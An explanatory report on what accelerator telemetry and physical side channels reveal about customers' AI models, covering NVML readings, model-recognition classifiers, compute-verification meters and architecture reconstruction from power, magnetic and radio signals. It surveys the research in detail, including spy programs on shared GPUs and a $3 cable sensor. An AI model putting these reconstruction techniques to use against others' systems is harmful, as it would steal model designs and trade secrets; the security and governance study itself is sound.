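# What accelerator usage telemetry reveals about customers' models and business

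## What usage telemetry records and who can see it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Developers of large AI models run thousands of these chips at once, often as tenants (customers who rent accelerators) in a data centre that belongs to another company, the provider. Each working chip produces readings of how busy it is, how much memory it uses, how much power it draws and how hot it is. These readings, and those from servers and networks, are called telemetry. Operators collect telemetry to find failing hardware and keep expensive machines occupied. They also meter usage (record it for billing, audit or regulation) so they can charge for it.

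Telemetry contains none of the tenant's code or data, but it depends on what the code makes the chip do. It can therefore reveal things the tenant never meant to disclose, such as a model's size or the date its training began. Security researchers use the term "side channel" for a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information about it. Power draw is the standard example, because a chip draws more power when more of its transistors switch, and the program determines which ones switch. Electromagnetic fields and sound can also reveal information about a computation. Exploiting a side channel used to require an instrument beside the machine, but a modern accelerator has a power sensor on its circuit board, and ordinary monitoring software logs the readings.

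### What an AI model does to a chip

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by tables of numbers and passes the result to the next. Those numbers are the model's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training means finding good values for the parameters, and inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

In each training step, the chips run a batch of data forward through the model's layers, measure the error in the output, work backward to find how each parameter should change (the gradients), and update the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who trains a model. A training run repeats these steps many thousands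 of times, which gives its power draw and network traffic a rhythm that inference usually lacks.

Large models need many chips, and two common ways to share the work are data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. Under data parallelism, copies of the model train on different data and combine their gradients at each step, which sends a burst of traffic across the network. Under pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next, which produces smaller and more frequent transfers between fixed neighbours. Someone who sees only the traffic can sometimes tell which arrangement is in use.

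### The nine readings

NVIDIA dominates the market for AI accelerators, and its driver software includes a monitoring library, the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari used nine of its readings: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, core clock speed, memory clock speed, PCIe traffic sent, and PCIe traffic received. PCIe is the link between an accelerator and its host server. They took each reading once a second, or at 1 hertz (Hz). A series of readings over time is called a trace. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

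NVIDIA's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the past sample period in which at least one kernel (a single program running on the GPU) was executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel that runs without a pause therefore produces a reading of 100%, even if it keeps only a fifth of the cores busy. Memory utilisation is the percentage of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory, regardless of how full that memory was. A separate figure, memory used, gives the amount occupied in bytes. Anyone estimating a model's size would start with memory used, because the parameters have to fit somewhere, though software often reserves much more memory than they need.

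Power is the most closely studied of the nine, but the built-in measurement is rather poor. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the current NVML manual, the standard reading on most recent chips is an average over one second, while the A100 and older chips return an instantaneous value. NVIDIA added a separate instantaneous option in 2023, but *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source measuring device, reports that the sensor still supplies only about ten new values a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the built-in readings of more than 70 GPUs with those of an external meter. On the A100 and H100, two of NVIDIA's main data-centre chips, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time, so the chip could draw a very different amount of power during the other 75% without the record showing it. In one test on an A100, repeated runs of the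 same kernel produced readings from 80 to 200 watts. These gaps make it harder for researchers to add up energy use, but they give a tenant worried about disclosure some modest, accidental protection, because the record will mostly miss events lasting a few milliseconds, such as the computation of a single layer.

Temperature follows power with a delay, because metal takes time to warm and cool. The two clock speeds show when the chip has slowed to stay within a power or temperature limit. NVML counts PCIe bytes over a 20-millisecond window, so a monitor that takes one reading a second covers only a fiftieth of each second, and any estimate of total traffic assumes that the rest was similar.

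### Counters, logs and bills

Profiling counters record more detail about activity inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its data-centre monitoring software, lists counters for the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (circuits for multiplying matrices) were active, with separate figures for different numerical precisions, and for the bytes sent over NVLink, the direct connection between accelerators. The software samples these counters once a second by default and at most every 100 milliseconds. Each reading is an average over the interval, so a gigabyte sent in one second registers as a gigabyte per second whether it was sent steadily or in a single burst. The counters also do not show which kernel was responsible. On chips since the Hopper generation, NVML offers similar counters, also with at least 100 milliseconds between samples. Wassermann, Dollenbacher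 and colleagues (2026) tested the NVML counters in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* and found that the utilisation of the cores sometimes exceeded that of the whole GPU, so readings with similar names may not measure the same thing.

Developers' profilers attribute activity to individual kernels, but they slow the job down. Rahman and Tajdari cite one proposed monitoring scheme whose profiler adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. No provider would run such a profiler continuously on a customer's work.

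Other records come from outside the chip. Network equipment can keep flow records, which give the sender, receiver, volume and time of each exchange but not its contents. A cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, logs who requested accelerators, how many they requested, and when each job started and stopped. A bill lists the machine type and the number of chip-hours. A chip-hour is one accelerator used or reserved for one hour.

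| Record | What it covers | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|
| NVML readings | One accelerator: activity, memory, power, temperature, clocks, PCIe traffic | About 1 second |
| Profiling counters | One accelerator: activity of its internal parts, traffic to other accelerators | 1 second by default, 100 milliseconds at the finest |
| Network flow records | Pairs of machines: volume and timing of traffic | Seconds to minutes, depending on the operator's settings |
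| Scheduler logs | One job: owner, size, start and end | Minutes to weeks, the length of the job |
| Bills | One customer: machines and chip-hours | Seconds to hours for on-demand rental, days to months for reservations |

### Five observers

Another tenant on the same chip normally sees the least. NVIDIA's software can divide a single GPU into as many as seven partitions for different users. On an undivided machine, any user can read the power sensor without administrator rights, as Yang and colleagues point out, but sharing removes some readings. NVML does not support per-process utilisation on partitioned chips, or PCIe traffic inside a virtual machine with a virtual GPU. Ordinary users could once read the profiling counters too. The 2018 paper *Rendered Insecure* argued that side-channel attacks on GPUs were practical, and NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators,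 who can lift the restriction. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* support page explains the change to developers. A company that rents whole servers, as one training a large model would, does not share its chips with other tenants.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers know about their customers, based on privacy policies, other public material and six interviews with commercial providers. All providers have customers' names, addresses and payment details, along with the hardware each customer requested and the hours of use. They also collect power consumption and the traffic between servers to keep the cluster working properly. Some collect utilisation and memory activity for individual accelerators. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code, data or hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as the size of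 each batch). Providers use the records for billing, maintenance and marketing, and share some of them with outside vendors. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage. Providers' access to this information is especially sensitive because several of the largest develop AI models themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do.

The chip vendor sees the usage of machines that report to its own monitoring service. NVIDIA's service is Fleet Intelligence, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the software agent gathers from each enrolled machine, including the serial number of every GPU, the machine's public and private network addresses, the time of its last restart, clock speeds and memory used. NVIDIA gives a plausible maintenance reason for each item. It also states that private addresses help to group machines on the same internal network, so the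 data can show how many accelerators belong to one cluster as well as the condition of each one.

A regulator or auditor usually sees no telemetry, only the reports that companies choose or are required to make. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Under such a rule, the authority receives a developer's statement about a run and has to find another way to check that statement.

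An outsider with no account on the machine and no contract with its owner can still measure its physical effects, which can be surprisingly informative at close range. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and 2025 work in which researchers inferred a GPU's activity from the power at a computer's USB or HDMI port. The external meter that Yang and colleagues attached took 5,000 samples a second, roughly 500 times the refresh rate of the GPU's built-in sensor. But it sat between the power supply and the GPU, where few outsiders can reach in a guarded data centre.

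These observers raise two different problems. A tenant who reads a neighbour's counters, or a stranger who puts a probe on a power cable, obtains information without permission. Engineers can treat that as a security fault and fix it, as NVIDIA did in its drivers. The provider, however, collected its readings lawfully, for purposes the customer accepted. It breaches no security if it later infers from them that a customer has begun an unusually large training run, and cutting off its access to the readings would also stop the maintenance the customer is paying for. The second problem is therefore how the provider may use information it already holds.

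Telemetry can reveal what a model's owner is doing even when it doesn't expose the model's contents, and for a business that activity can be the more valuable secret. Descriptions of telemetry as harmless tend to overlook this. Heim and colleagues call the information that providers already have largely non-confidential, though they add in a footnote that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari describe the nine readings as "privacy-preserving" because they give no access to parameters, training data or hyperparameters. That is accurate for the model's contents, but the same paper shows how well the readings distinguish training from other work.

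### Meters that the user cannot reset

Some governments and researchers want usage records because of what they reveal. New and possibly dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in very large training runs, and the authorities mostly depend on developers' own accounts of those runs. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep selected, high-level information about each customer's usage, which could later support or contradict a developer's report. Providers would also secure the infrastructure, verify what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

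Much of this needs nothing beyond billing data. To estimate the computation available to a customer, which Heim and colleagues call its compute budget, a provider multiplies four numbers:

*computation = number of accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds of use × average utilisation*

Utilisation here means the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, not the share of time they are busy, which NVML reports. If a customer rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), and each can perform 10^15 operations a second, an assumed utilisation of 40% gives a total of about 10^24 operations. This is a hundredth of the threshold in the rescinded order. The customer may have used those operations for one training run, twenty small ones or serving a finished model, so the total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run but doesn't show that one took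 place. Readings from the chips and the network can narrow down the possibilities.

Records of this kind are only as reliable as whoever keeps them, and a developer that owns its data centre would be keeping records on itself. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose building the measurement into the chip instead. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They argue that chips are a practical point of control because they can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, and because only a handful of companies make them. If outsiders could trust the measurements, rival companies or states might also be able to verify that the others are keeping to an agreement, and would have less reason to race ahead just because they suspect the others of breaking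 it.

Existing performance counters cannot do this job, since the user controls them and can set them back to zero. A secure meter would count similar things but stay out of the user's reach, with a reset only on permitted occasions such as the renewal of a licence. O'Gara and colleagues name five quantities that it should be able to count:

- the volume of data moved to and from memory
- the volume of data moved off the chip
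- the number of arithmetic operations
- the total number of instructions
- the use of the tensor cores

The list omits power and temperature. A running total generally reveals less than a trace, but how much less depends on how often someone reads it. An operation count read once a year gives little beyond that year's total computation. If the same count is read every second, subtracting each reading from the next gives the number of operations in each second. This is a trace again, and it measures the chip's work better than GPU utilisation does. The reading interval therefore matters to confidentiality about as much as the choice of quantities.

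O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies may fear for their trade secrets, and that a leak could speed up the race the meters are supposed to calm, because developers would learn of their competitors' breakthroughs. They recommend that a chip disclose only narrowly specified data, ideally with its owner's knowledge and consent, and that designers protect it against spying through its power use, electromagnetic emissions and sound. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to encrypted calls. It never caught on, partly because people objected on privacy grounds and partly because its weaknesses could have led to leaks.

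## Recognising a known model from routine monitoring data

Many companies that rent accelerators download a model that another developer has published, perhaps adapt it to their own data, and build a product on it. To find out what such a company is running, an observer only has to identify the published model. Recognition means matching a trace to one entry on a list of models that the observer has already measured. It is easier than reconstruction, which works out the structure of a model that is not on the list.

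Operators have ordinary reasons to recognise jobs. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition built on monitoring logs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The competition's organisers hoped to cut energy use, improve scheduling and catch violations of the cluster's rules. Outsiders would have other uses for a model's name. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) points out that developers often adapt a model to one field, so its identity hints at the product's purpose. It also notes that every model has its own weaknesses, which an attacker who knows the name can target. A competitor could also estimate the service's running costs, since the size of a published model is public.

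### From a trace to a name

The method has four steps, and they hardly vary from study to study.

1. The observer runs every model on the list many times, records a trace of each run, and stores it with the model's name.
2. Software reduces each trace to a fixed set of numbers, called features. Average power is a simple feature, and so is the amount by which power fluctuates.
3. The features and names go into a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features belong to which name.
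4. The observer records a trace from an unknown job and computes the same features, and the classifier returns the name that fits best.

Researchers measure accuracy by holding back some of the traces from the third step. They train the classifier on the rest (the training set), run it on the traces they held back (the test set), and count how many names it gets right. The result depends on the number of possible names, because a random guess is right far more often among four names than among twenty. The most important limitation in this literature is that the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on jobs that differ from those in the test set.

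### The MIT Supercloud baseline

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used part of the MIT logs to create an early public benchmark. They trained common neural networks on a cluster whose GPU servers each held two NVIDIA V100 chips, and labelled the resulting 3,430 jobs by hand. The classes were 26 versions of ten types of network. Most were image networks, and the rest were two language models and four networks for graph data. Some classes were closely related, including nine versions of U-Net (a network that divides an image into regions) and VGG networks with 11, 16 and 19 layers.

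Seven sensors supplied the data: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, the temperature of the chip, the temperature of its memory, and power. Tang and colleagues cut a 60-second sample from each series, with 540 readings per sensor, or nine a second. A sample therefore held 3,780 numbers. After putting all the sensors on a common scale, on which zero is the average, they reduced each sample to one number for every pair of sensors *i* and *j*:

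*s(i, j) = m(1, i) × m(1, j) + m(2, i) × m(2, j) + … + m(540, i) × m(540, j)*

Here *m(t, i)* is the reading of sensor *i* at moment *t*. The result is large when both sensors are above their averages at the same time, or both below. Seven sensors give 21 pairs, and pairing each sensor with itself adds seven more, for a total of 28 features, which Tang and colleagues call covariances. The sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the features contain almost no information about the order in which readings rose and fell. They record how high the readings were, how much they varied and which of them moved together.

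The best classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees that each compare the features with a series of thresholds and then vote on the model's name. It was right for 93.02% of samples from the middle of a job. The largest of the 26 classes held 243 of the 3,430 jobs, so always guessing that class would be right for about 7% of them. A more complex neural network that processed all 3,780 numbers in order did slightly worse, at 92.09%.

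The time of sampling clearly affected the results. On the first minute of a job, the same random forest scored only 81.80%, and no other method exceeded 83.17%. Tang and colleagues suggest that a job spends its first minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for any model. On minutes drawn at random, the random forest scored between 90% and 91%. This is probably the fairest figure for an operator who checks a job without knowing how far along it is.

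All of these scores may be too high because of how Tang and colleagues divided the data. The middle-of-job dataset contains 17,767 series from at most 3,430 jobs, or about five per job, because each GPU in a job produces its own series. All the series from one job carry the same label, and under data parallelism they look nearly alike because the GPUs work in step. Tang and colleagues report an 80/20 split between training and test series but mention no rule that kept the series from one job together. If they split at random, a test series from a five-GPU job would have at least one other series from the same job in the training set 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴). The classifier could then score well by matching series from the same job, which would not help it classify new jobs.

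The size of the effect is unknown. It could be small, because many jobs of the same class ran much the same code. Rahman and Tajdari avoided the problem in 2026 by putting all the data from each run on the same side of the split. Until someone repeats the MIT test that way, 93% is best treated as an upper bound on what the method achieved on this cluster.

### Energon: power and temperature alone

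*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user without administrator rights could learn from a GPU's power and temperature, whereas the MIT operators could log anything. It covers transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each containing several attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another. The numbers of layers and heads are two of the main choices in a transformer's design.

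They began with small translation models of their own on a laptop GPU. Power rose slightly while a model processed the input sentence in one pass. It then climbed in steps as the model generated the translation one word at a time, since each new word meant processing a longer sequence. Models with more layers drew more power and produced more steps. An image network run for comparison drew a steady 27.5 watts.

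The main experiments used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card. Each model processed inputs continuously for 120 seconds while software read the card's power and temperature seven times a second, slightly below the power sensor's refresh rate. Chaudhuri and colleagues collected 100 traces per model, letting the card cool to 28°C before each one, and trained a small neural network on 80% of them.

The test covered eight published language models from four families: four versions of T5, two models from Meta, one from Google and one called MarianMT. The classifier identified the right family in 89% of cases on average over five rounds of training and testing, and in 95% in its best round. With eight vision models, also from four families, the average was 84.75% and the best round 91.25%. These figures need a different baseline from MIT's. Half of the language models were versions of T5, so a program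 that always answered T5 would be right half the time.

Separate classifiers then identified the exact design within a family, and *Energon* reports 100% accuracy for this step. For the Meta language models, this meant telling a 12-layer model from a 24-layer one, and for T5, choosing among four models by their number of attention heads. Both results assume the family is already known, so if the first classifier is right 89% of the time, the whole procedure is too. In a harder test with nine transformers that Chaudhuri and colleagues built, the classifier always found the right number of heads. It also always found the right number of layers for designs with 8 or 32 heads, and did so in 96.25% of cases for those with 16.

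*Energon* describes these results as "extracting the architecture", which can mislead, because the classifier picks one of the configurations that Chaudhuri and colleagues had already measured rather than counting layers. They state that they trained it to detect known patterns. Given a transformer with 40 layers, it would return 6, 12, 24 or whichever listed value had the most similar power and temperature, with no sign of the error. They defend this approach by arguing that the most popular published transformers share a small set of designs. That argument is reasonable for a company that uses one of those transformers unchanged.

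A cloud GPU may run several programs at once, so Chaudhuri and colleagues repeated the test with other programs running on the card. With a matrix multiplication alongside, average accuracy was 89.25% for identifying the model family, 92% for telling the two Meta models apart and 87% for distinguishing the four T5 models. The family result is close to the undisturbed one, but T5 went from no errors to about one in eight, although the researchers describe these results as close to the undisturbed ones. If the errors at the two stages are independent, the procedure would identify the exact T5 model in about 78% of cases (0.8925 × 0.87). Accuracy fell only slightly further with three or four programs running.

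*Energon* describes two tenants in separate partitions of one GPU, created with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, where one tenant monitors the whole card's power and temperature to learn about the other. Its experiments do not test this case, because they used an A40, and NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists only the A100 and A30 from that generation as supporting MIG. The test programs must have shared the card in some other way. The attack may still work on cards that support MIG, because the power sensor measures the whole board however the software divides it. NVIDIA responded to the finding by advising customers to switch telemetry off for sensitive uses. A provider can monitor a customer's card without being a tenant on it.

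Temperature is another reason to doubt that the method would work as well in a data centre. Each trace began with a cool card, and part of the signal was how fast the card warmed up. A busy card in a data centre is already hot. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that cooling the card first would be unnecessary in practice because the same model would be running continuously, but once a card reaches a steady temperature, its readings no longer include the warm-up. A classifier for such cards would have to be trained on traces from cards that are already warm.

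### Models that are not on the list

In both studies every test trace came from a model on the list. A provider's customers offer no such guarantee, and the effect on accuracy is easy to work out. Suppose that a provider has 1,000 jobs to identify, that 200 of them run a model on its list, and that the classifier is right for 93% of those. It labels 186 of them correctly. If every job must receive a label, the other 800 also get the name of some listed model, and all 800 of those names are wrong. Only 186 of the 1,000 labels are right, or 18.6%. More generally:

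*share of labels that are right = share of jobs on the list × accuracy on listed models*

Improving the classifier does little about this. A perfect one would raise the figure from 18.6% to 20%.

The obvious remedy is to let the classifier return "unknown" when nothing on the list fits well, which researchers call open-set recognition. *Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (2022) defines the task for records of computer memory use. A program must assign each sequence to one of the known classes or to a single class for everything else, and the test includes workloads that were absent from training. Suppose the provider's classifier rejected 90% of the unlisted jobs but also 5% of the listed ones. It would then label 190 listed jobs, about 177 of them correctly, and mislabel 80 unlisted ones. The change would remove 720 wrong labels and nine or ten correct ones, and about 65%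 of the remaining labels would be right.

| Share of jobs on the list | Labels that are right if every job gets one | Labels that are right if "unknown" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.6% | 65% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 84% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 92% |

The last column depends on the assumed rejection rates, which are its weak point. When a company modifies a published model, the result is close to a listed entry but not identical, so it will be harder for a classifier to reject than a weather simulation. Arefin and Serwadda (2021) directly tested how similar such related models look in practice in *Deep Neural Exposure*, though with image networks on a desktop computer. In their scenario, an observer buys a piece of software, cannot read its code, and records the GPU's power draw while the software classifies pictures.

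Choosing among ten well-known networks, Arefin and Serwadda's random forest identified the network behind just under 83% of the traces when the input pictures were a random assortment, and just under 74% when they were all of cats and dogs. The networks were the same in both cases, so the input alone can shift accuracy by nine percentage points. Arefin and Serwadda conclude that an observer should choose varied inputs, but a provider watching a customer's service cannot choose the inputs.

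They then trained the classifier on seven of these networks and asked it to name the family of each of 32 variants from the same seven families. It was right 42% of the time, against about 14% for a random guess. When they trained it on all 32 variants and asked for the exact one, accuracy rose to 64%, against 3% for a random guess. The classifier did better despite having more answers to choose from because it had already seen measurements of the exact models it had to identify.

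Accuracy on unfamiliar networks may be lower than 42%, because the classifier may have already trained on some of the 32 variants. Six of them, including ResNet 18 and VGG 11, have the same names as networks in the original list of ten. Even at 42%, the predicted family is wrong more often than right, so it is only a hint that needs other evidence. The classifier also could not return "unknown", so the experiment measures how poorly it labels close relatives of known networks when forced to choose, but not how many of them a rejection rule would catch.

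### Other machines and larger models

Studies from 2026 have moved on to language models and recent chips, and some have tested what happens when the machine changes. The most direct evidence comes from Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who worked with NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. Their signal comes from a program running in one partition of the GPU, not from routine telemetry. It times how long the system takes to move the program's data between the processor's memory and the GPU's, and those delays depend partly on what a neighbour in another partition is doing. These tests ran across real partitions, unlike the *Energon* tests.

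Nazaraliyev and colleagues' best classifier identified which of 20 language models was running about 94% of the time, with 100 traces of each model. They then trained a classifier on traces from a GH200 at CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on traces of the same 20 models from a GH200 at Lambda, a commercial provider. The two machines had the same chip but different versions of the driver and other NVIDIA software, and accuracy fell to 72%.

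A blind guess would be right 5% of the time, so Nazaraliyev and colleagues reasonably take the 72% as evidence that the signature belongs to the model and not only to one machine. But the error rate rose from about one in seventeen to more than one in four, even though the second test added no new models. Part of the increase may come from the method, since the second test used a different classifier and different features. Even so, accuracy on one machine is a poor guide to accuracy on another, and *Energon* and the MIT benchmark report only single-machine accuracy. In the example of 1,000 jobs, an accuracy of 72% would mean correct labels for 144 of the 200 jobs on the list.

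A provider can reduce this loss by measuring the models on its list on every type of machine it owns. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that this helps a great deal, though their classifier has a much simpler task, telling whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. When they trained it on data from one type of data-centre GPU and tested it on another, it was right more than 90% of the time. When they trained it on a consumer card and tested it on a data-centre card, accuracy was often below 50%, no better than chance. When they pooled data from eight types of GPU and tested on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised jobs exceeded 99%, whichever type they left out.

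A classifier can identify the broad type of a job even if it wasn't trained on the model being run. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 with a probe on its power cable while the GPU ran 17 published language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. They kept all traces of the test models out of the training set, and the classifier still sorted jobs into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This is possible because new models train in much the same way as old ones. That similarity doesn't help a classifier name a new model, which it can do only after someone has measured that model.

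More detailed readings do not remove that limit. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a developer's profiler that reads counters for each kernel and is too slow for continuous use. According to Rahman and Tajdari's summary, it distinguishes families of inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters. These scores are close to those of *Energon*, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. The code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, lists two consumer cards and the H100 as the tested hardware. So far there is little sign that a provider would need such detailed readings to recognise a published model.

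The lack of tests on the largest models is a larger gap in the evidence. The biggest language models in *Energon* have about 3 billion parameters, and both that study and *PAGE404* ran each model on a single GPU. The largest published models have to be split across many chips. Their traces would depend on both the model and how the operator split it, so a list of known models might need an entry for each common way of splitting each one. However, a provider would have a trace from every chip, and the MIT jobs that used several GPUs show that such data is easy to collect.

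### Who can build a good list

The provider is better placed than other observers to recognise a known model. It owns the machines its customers use, so it can run every popular published model on each type of chip with the usual software. It also knows which models some customers use, because they announce it or mention it when they ask for technical support. An outsider or a neighbouring tenant has to guess the hardware and the settings.

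A provider can also recognise a repeated job without knowing which model it runs. If it stores the features of a customer's past jobs, it can check whether today's trace matches one from last month. A match suggests that the customer is still running the same model. If the traces stop matching after a long series of matches, that suggests the customer has replaced it. None of the studies above tested this, but the comparison is the same, and recognition has worked best when the machines and software were the same, as they would be here.

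A customer's exposure depends mostly on where its model comes from. A start-up that serves a published model unchanged is easy to recognise, but it may not mind, since many such companies say openly what they use. A developer's own new model cannot be matched to a known model, at least until the provider has observed it running for a while. Its design is usually the more valuable secret, and an observer who wants it has to reconstruct it from the monitoring data.

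## Reconstructing an unknown architecture from fine-grained signals

A chip has to compute even a new, unknown model one operation at a time. With a fast enough trace, an observer can split the record where one operation ends and the next begins, label each piece, and estimate the size of each operation. This gives the model's architecture, including the number, types and order of its layers and the dimensions of each. Researchers have reconstructed small and medium-sized networks this way since about 2018, often accurately. Almost all of them relied on thousands or millions of readings a second, or on a separate set of readings for every kernel, which is far more detail than ordinary usage records contain.

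### Why layers look different

*KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating language models, explains that a kernel's speed on a GPU is limited either by how many operations the chip can perform each second or by how many bytes it can move to and from main memory each second. Which limit applies depends on the kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved.

Multiplying two square matrices of width 4,096 takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³). In a 16-bit format, the two matrices and their product occupy about 101 million bytes, so the intensity is roughly 1,365 operations per byte. An activation function, which adjusts each number separately (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), may perform one operation for every four bytes. The multiplication keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while the activation spends most of its short running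 time waiting for data from memory, so the two differ in duration, power and memory traffic.

The same quantities contain information about a layer's dimensions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of these attacks, gives an example from *Cache Telepathy*, a 2020 study of networks running on ordinary processors. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and software usually computes this as a matrix multiplication. Suppose the observer knows that the filter matrix measures 64 by 576 and that the layer's input has 64 channels. Each filter then has 576 ÷ 64 = 9 numbers per channel, so it is 3 by 3.

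Neighbouring layers also must fit together, which rules out most of the remaining possibilities. For VGG-16, a well-known image network, *Cache Telepathy* reduced the number of candidate designs from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, the number fell from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512.

Large language models have a simpler overall structure because, as *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) points out, each is a stack of identical blocks. An observer who reconstructs one block and counts the repetitions has most of the architecture.

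### A three-dollar sensor on a power cable

The most thorough demonstration is *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022), the power-cable study that Rahman and Tajdari cite. The researchers held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and recorded the field 47,000 times a second. The field follows the current in the cable, which follows the chip's workload. The GPU finishes each operation, which the paper calls a step, and idles briefly before starting the next, so a sharp drop in the signal marks each boundary.

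The observer sends the network one batch of inputs. A classifier then labels every sample in the trace with a type of step, using the samples before and after it as context, since some steps usually follow others. A second set of programs estimates each layer's dimensions from the strength and length of its segment and of the segment after it. These estimates are slightly wrong and often contradict one another. The final stage therefore searches for the whole numbers that lie closest to all the estimates and still describe a network that could run. Each layer's output must match the next layer's input, and in an ordinary convolutional layer the sizes must obey a formula, rounded down to a whole number:

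*output width = (input width + 2 × padding − filter width) ÷ stride + 1*

Padding is the number of pixels added at each edge, and stride is the distance the filter moves at each step. With a filter width of 7, padding of 3 and a stride of 2, an image 224 pixels wide gives an output 112 wide. If the program had first estimated the next layer's input width as 110, this rule would correct it to 112.

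Maia and colleagues trained the system on 500 networks with 70,933 steps in total and tested it on 64 others, some with more than 500 steps. On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of samples correctly, but convolutions take so long that they supplied three-quarters of the samples, so a program that always output "convolution" would score 75%. The classifier did much worse on brief steps. It correctly labelled only 51% of the samples from the sigmoid activation function and 56% of those from another, tanh.

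The method recovered the complete sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 networks. Across all 64, correcting the sequence would have taken edits equal to 11.8% of the network's steps on average. Since 40 networks needed no edits, the average for the other 24 was about 31%. Accuracy for the dimensions of convolutional layers averaged 96% to 97%.

Maia and colleagues also reconstructed seven standard image networks and trained the copies from scratch on the original data. The copies were at most about 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The system's own training data included variants of VGG and ResNet, the families to which six of the seven belong, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A test with four small networks from the internet that were not in the training data is more convincing. Inputs designed to fool the reconstructed copies fooled the originals about as often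 as inputs designed with the exact architecture.

The experiment depended on favourable conditions. The observer had to know the input size, and Maia and colleagues also assumed a known batch size when estimating dimensions. Standard image networks needed batches of roughly 64 to 96 images, because a smaller batch leaves much of the GPU idle and weakens the signal. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 was 94.5% accurate on another in a different computer. For types of GPU missing from the training data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, depending on how closely the training cards resembled the target.

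Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method's range. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, they used an antenna to pick up radio emissions from five types of high-end consumer GPU, at distances of up to six metres and through walls. They took 8 million samples a second and report 97.6% accuracy in identifying layers and 94.0% in estimating their dimensions, without knowing the input or batch size. They also tested transformer layers, which Maia and colleagues had not.

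Xiao and colleagues first trained their system on records of the GPU's memory traffic, which are easier to collect, and then adjusted it with a smaller set of radio signals. This works because memory traffic and radio signals rise and fall together as the GPU moves from one layer to the next. Sufficiently frequent readings of memory traffic would therefore contain much of the same information about layers. Memory traffic is one of the five quantities that O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter to count, so such a meter would need a minimum interval between readings.

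### Spy programs on a shared GPU

An observer without physical access to the hardware may still be able to run a program on it. *Rendered Insecure*, the 2018 paper that led NVIDIA to restrict its profiling counters, showed that one program could use those counters to infer the size of a layer in another program's neural network. *Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recovered whole architectures.

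Programs that share a GPU may take turns, and each switch between them, called a context switch, causes delays that depend on what the other program was doing. In the attack that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, the spy program ran many small kernels to interrupt the target more often. This stretched each of the target's layers over a longer period, so the spy could take more readings per layer through NVIDIA's profiling interface. Classifiers then labelled the layers and estimated their dimensions, and common design rules, such as pooling after convolution, helped correct mistakes. The method recovered two image networks, VGG-16 and ZFNet, with high precision. The following year, Jeon, Karimian and Lehman (2021) reported in *A New Foe in GPUs* that the power readings of a shared GPU also revealed a few core characteristics of a network.

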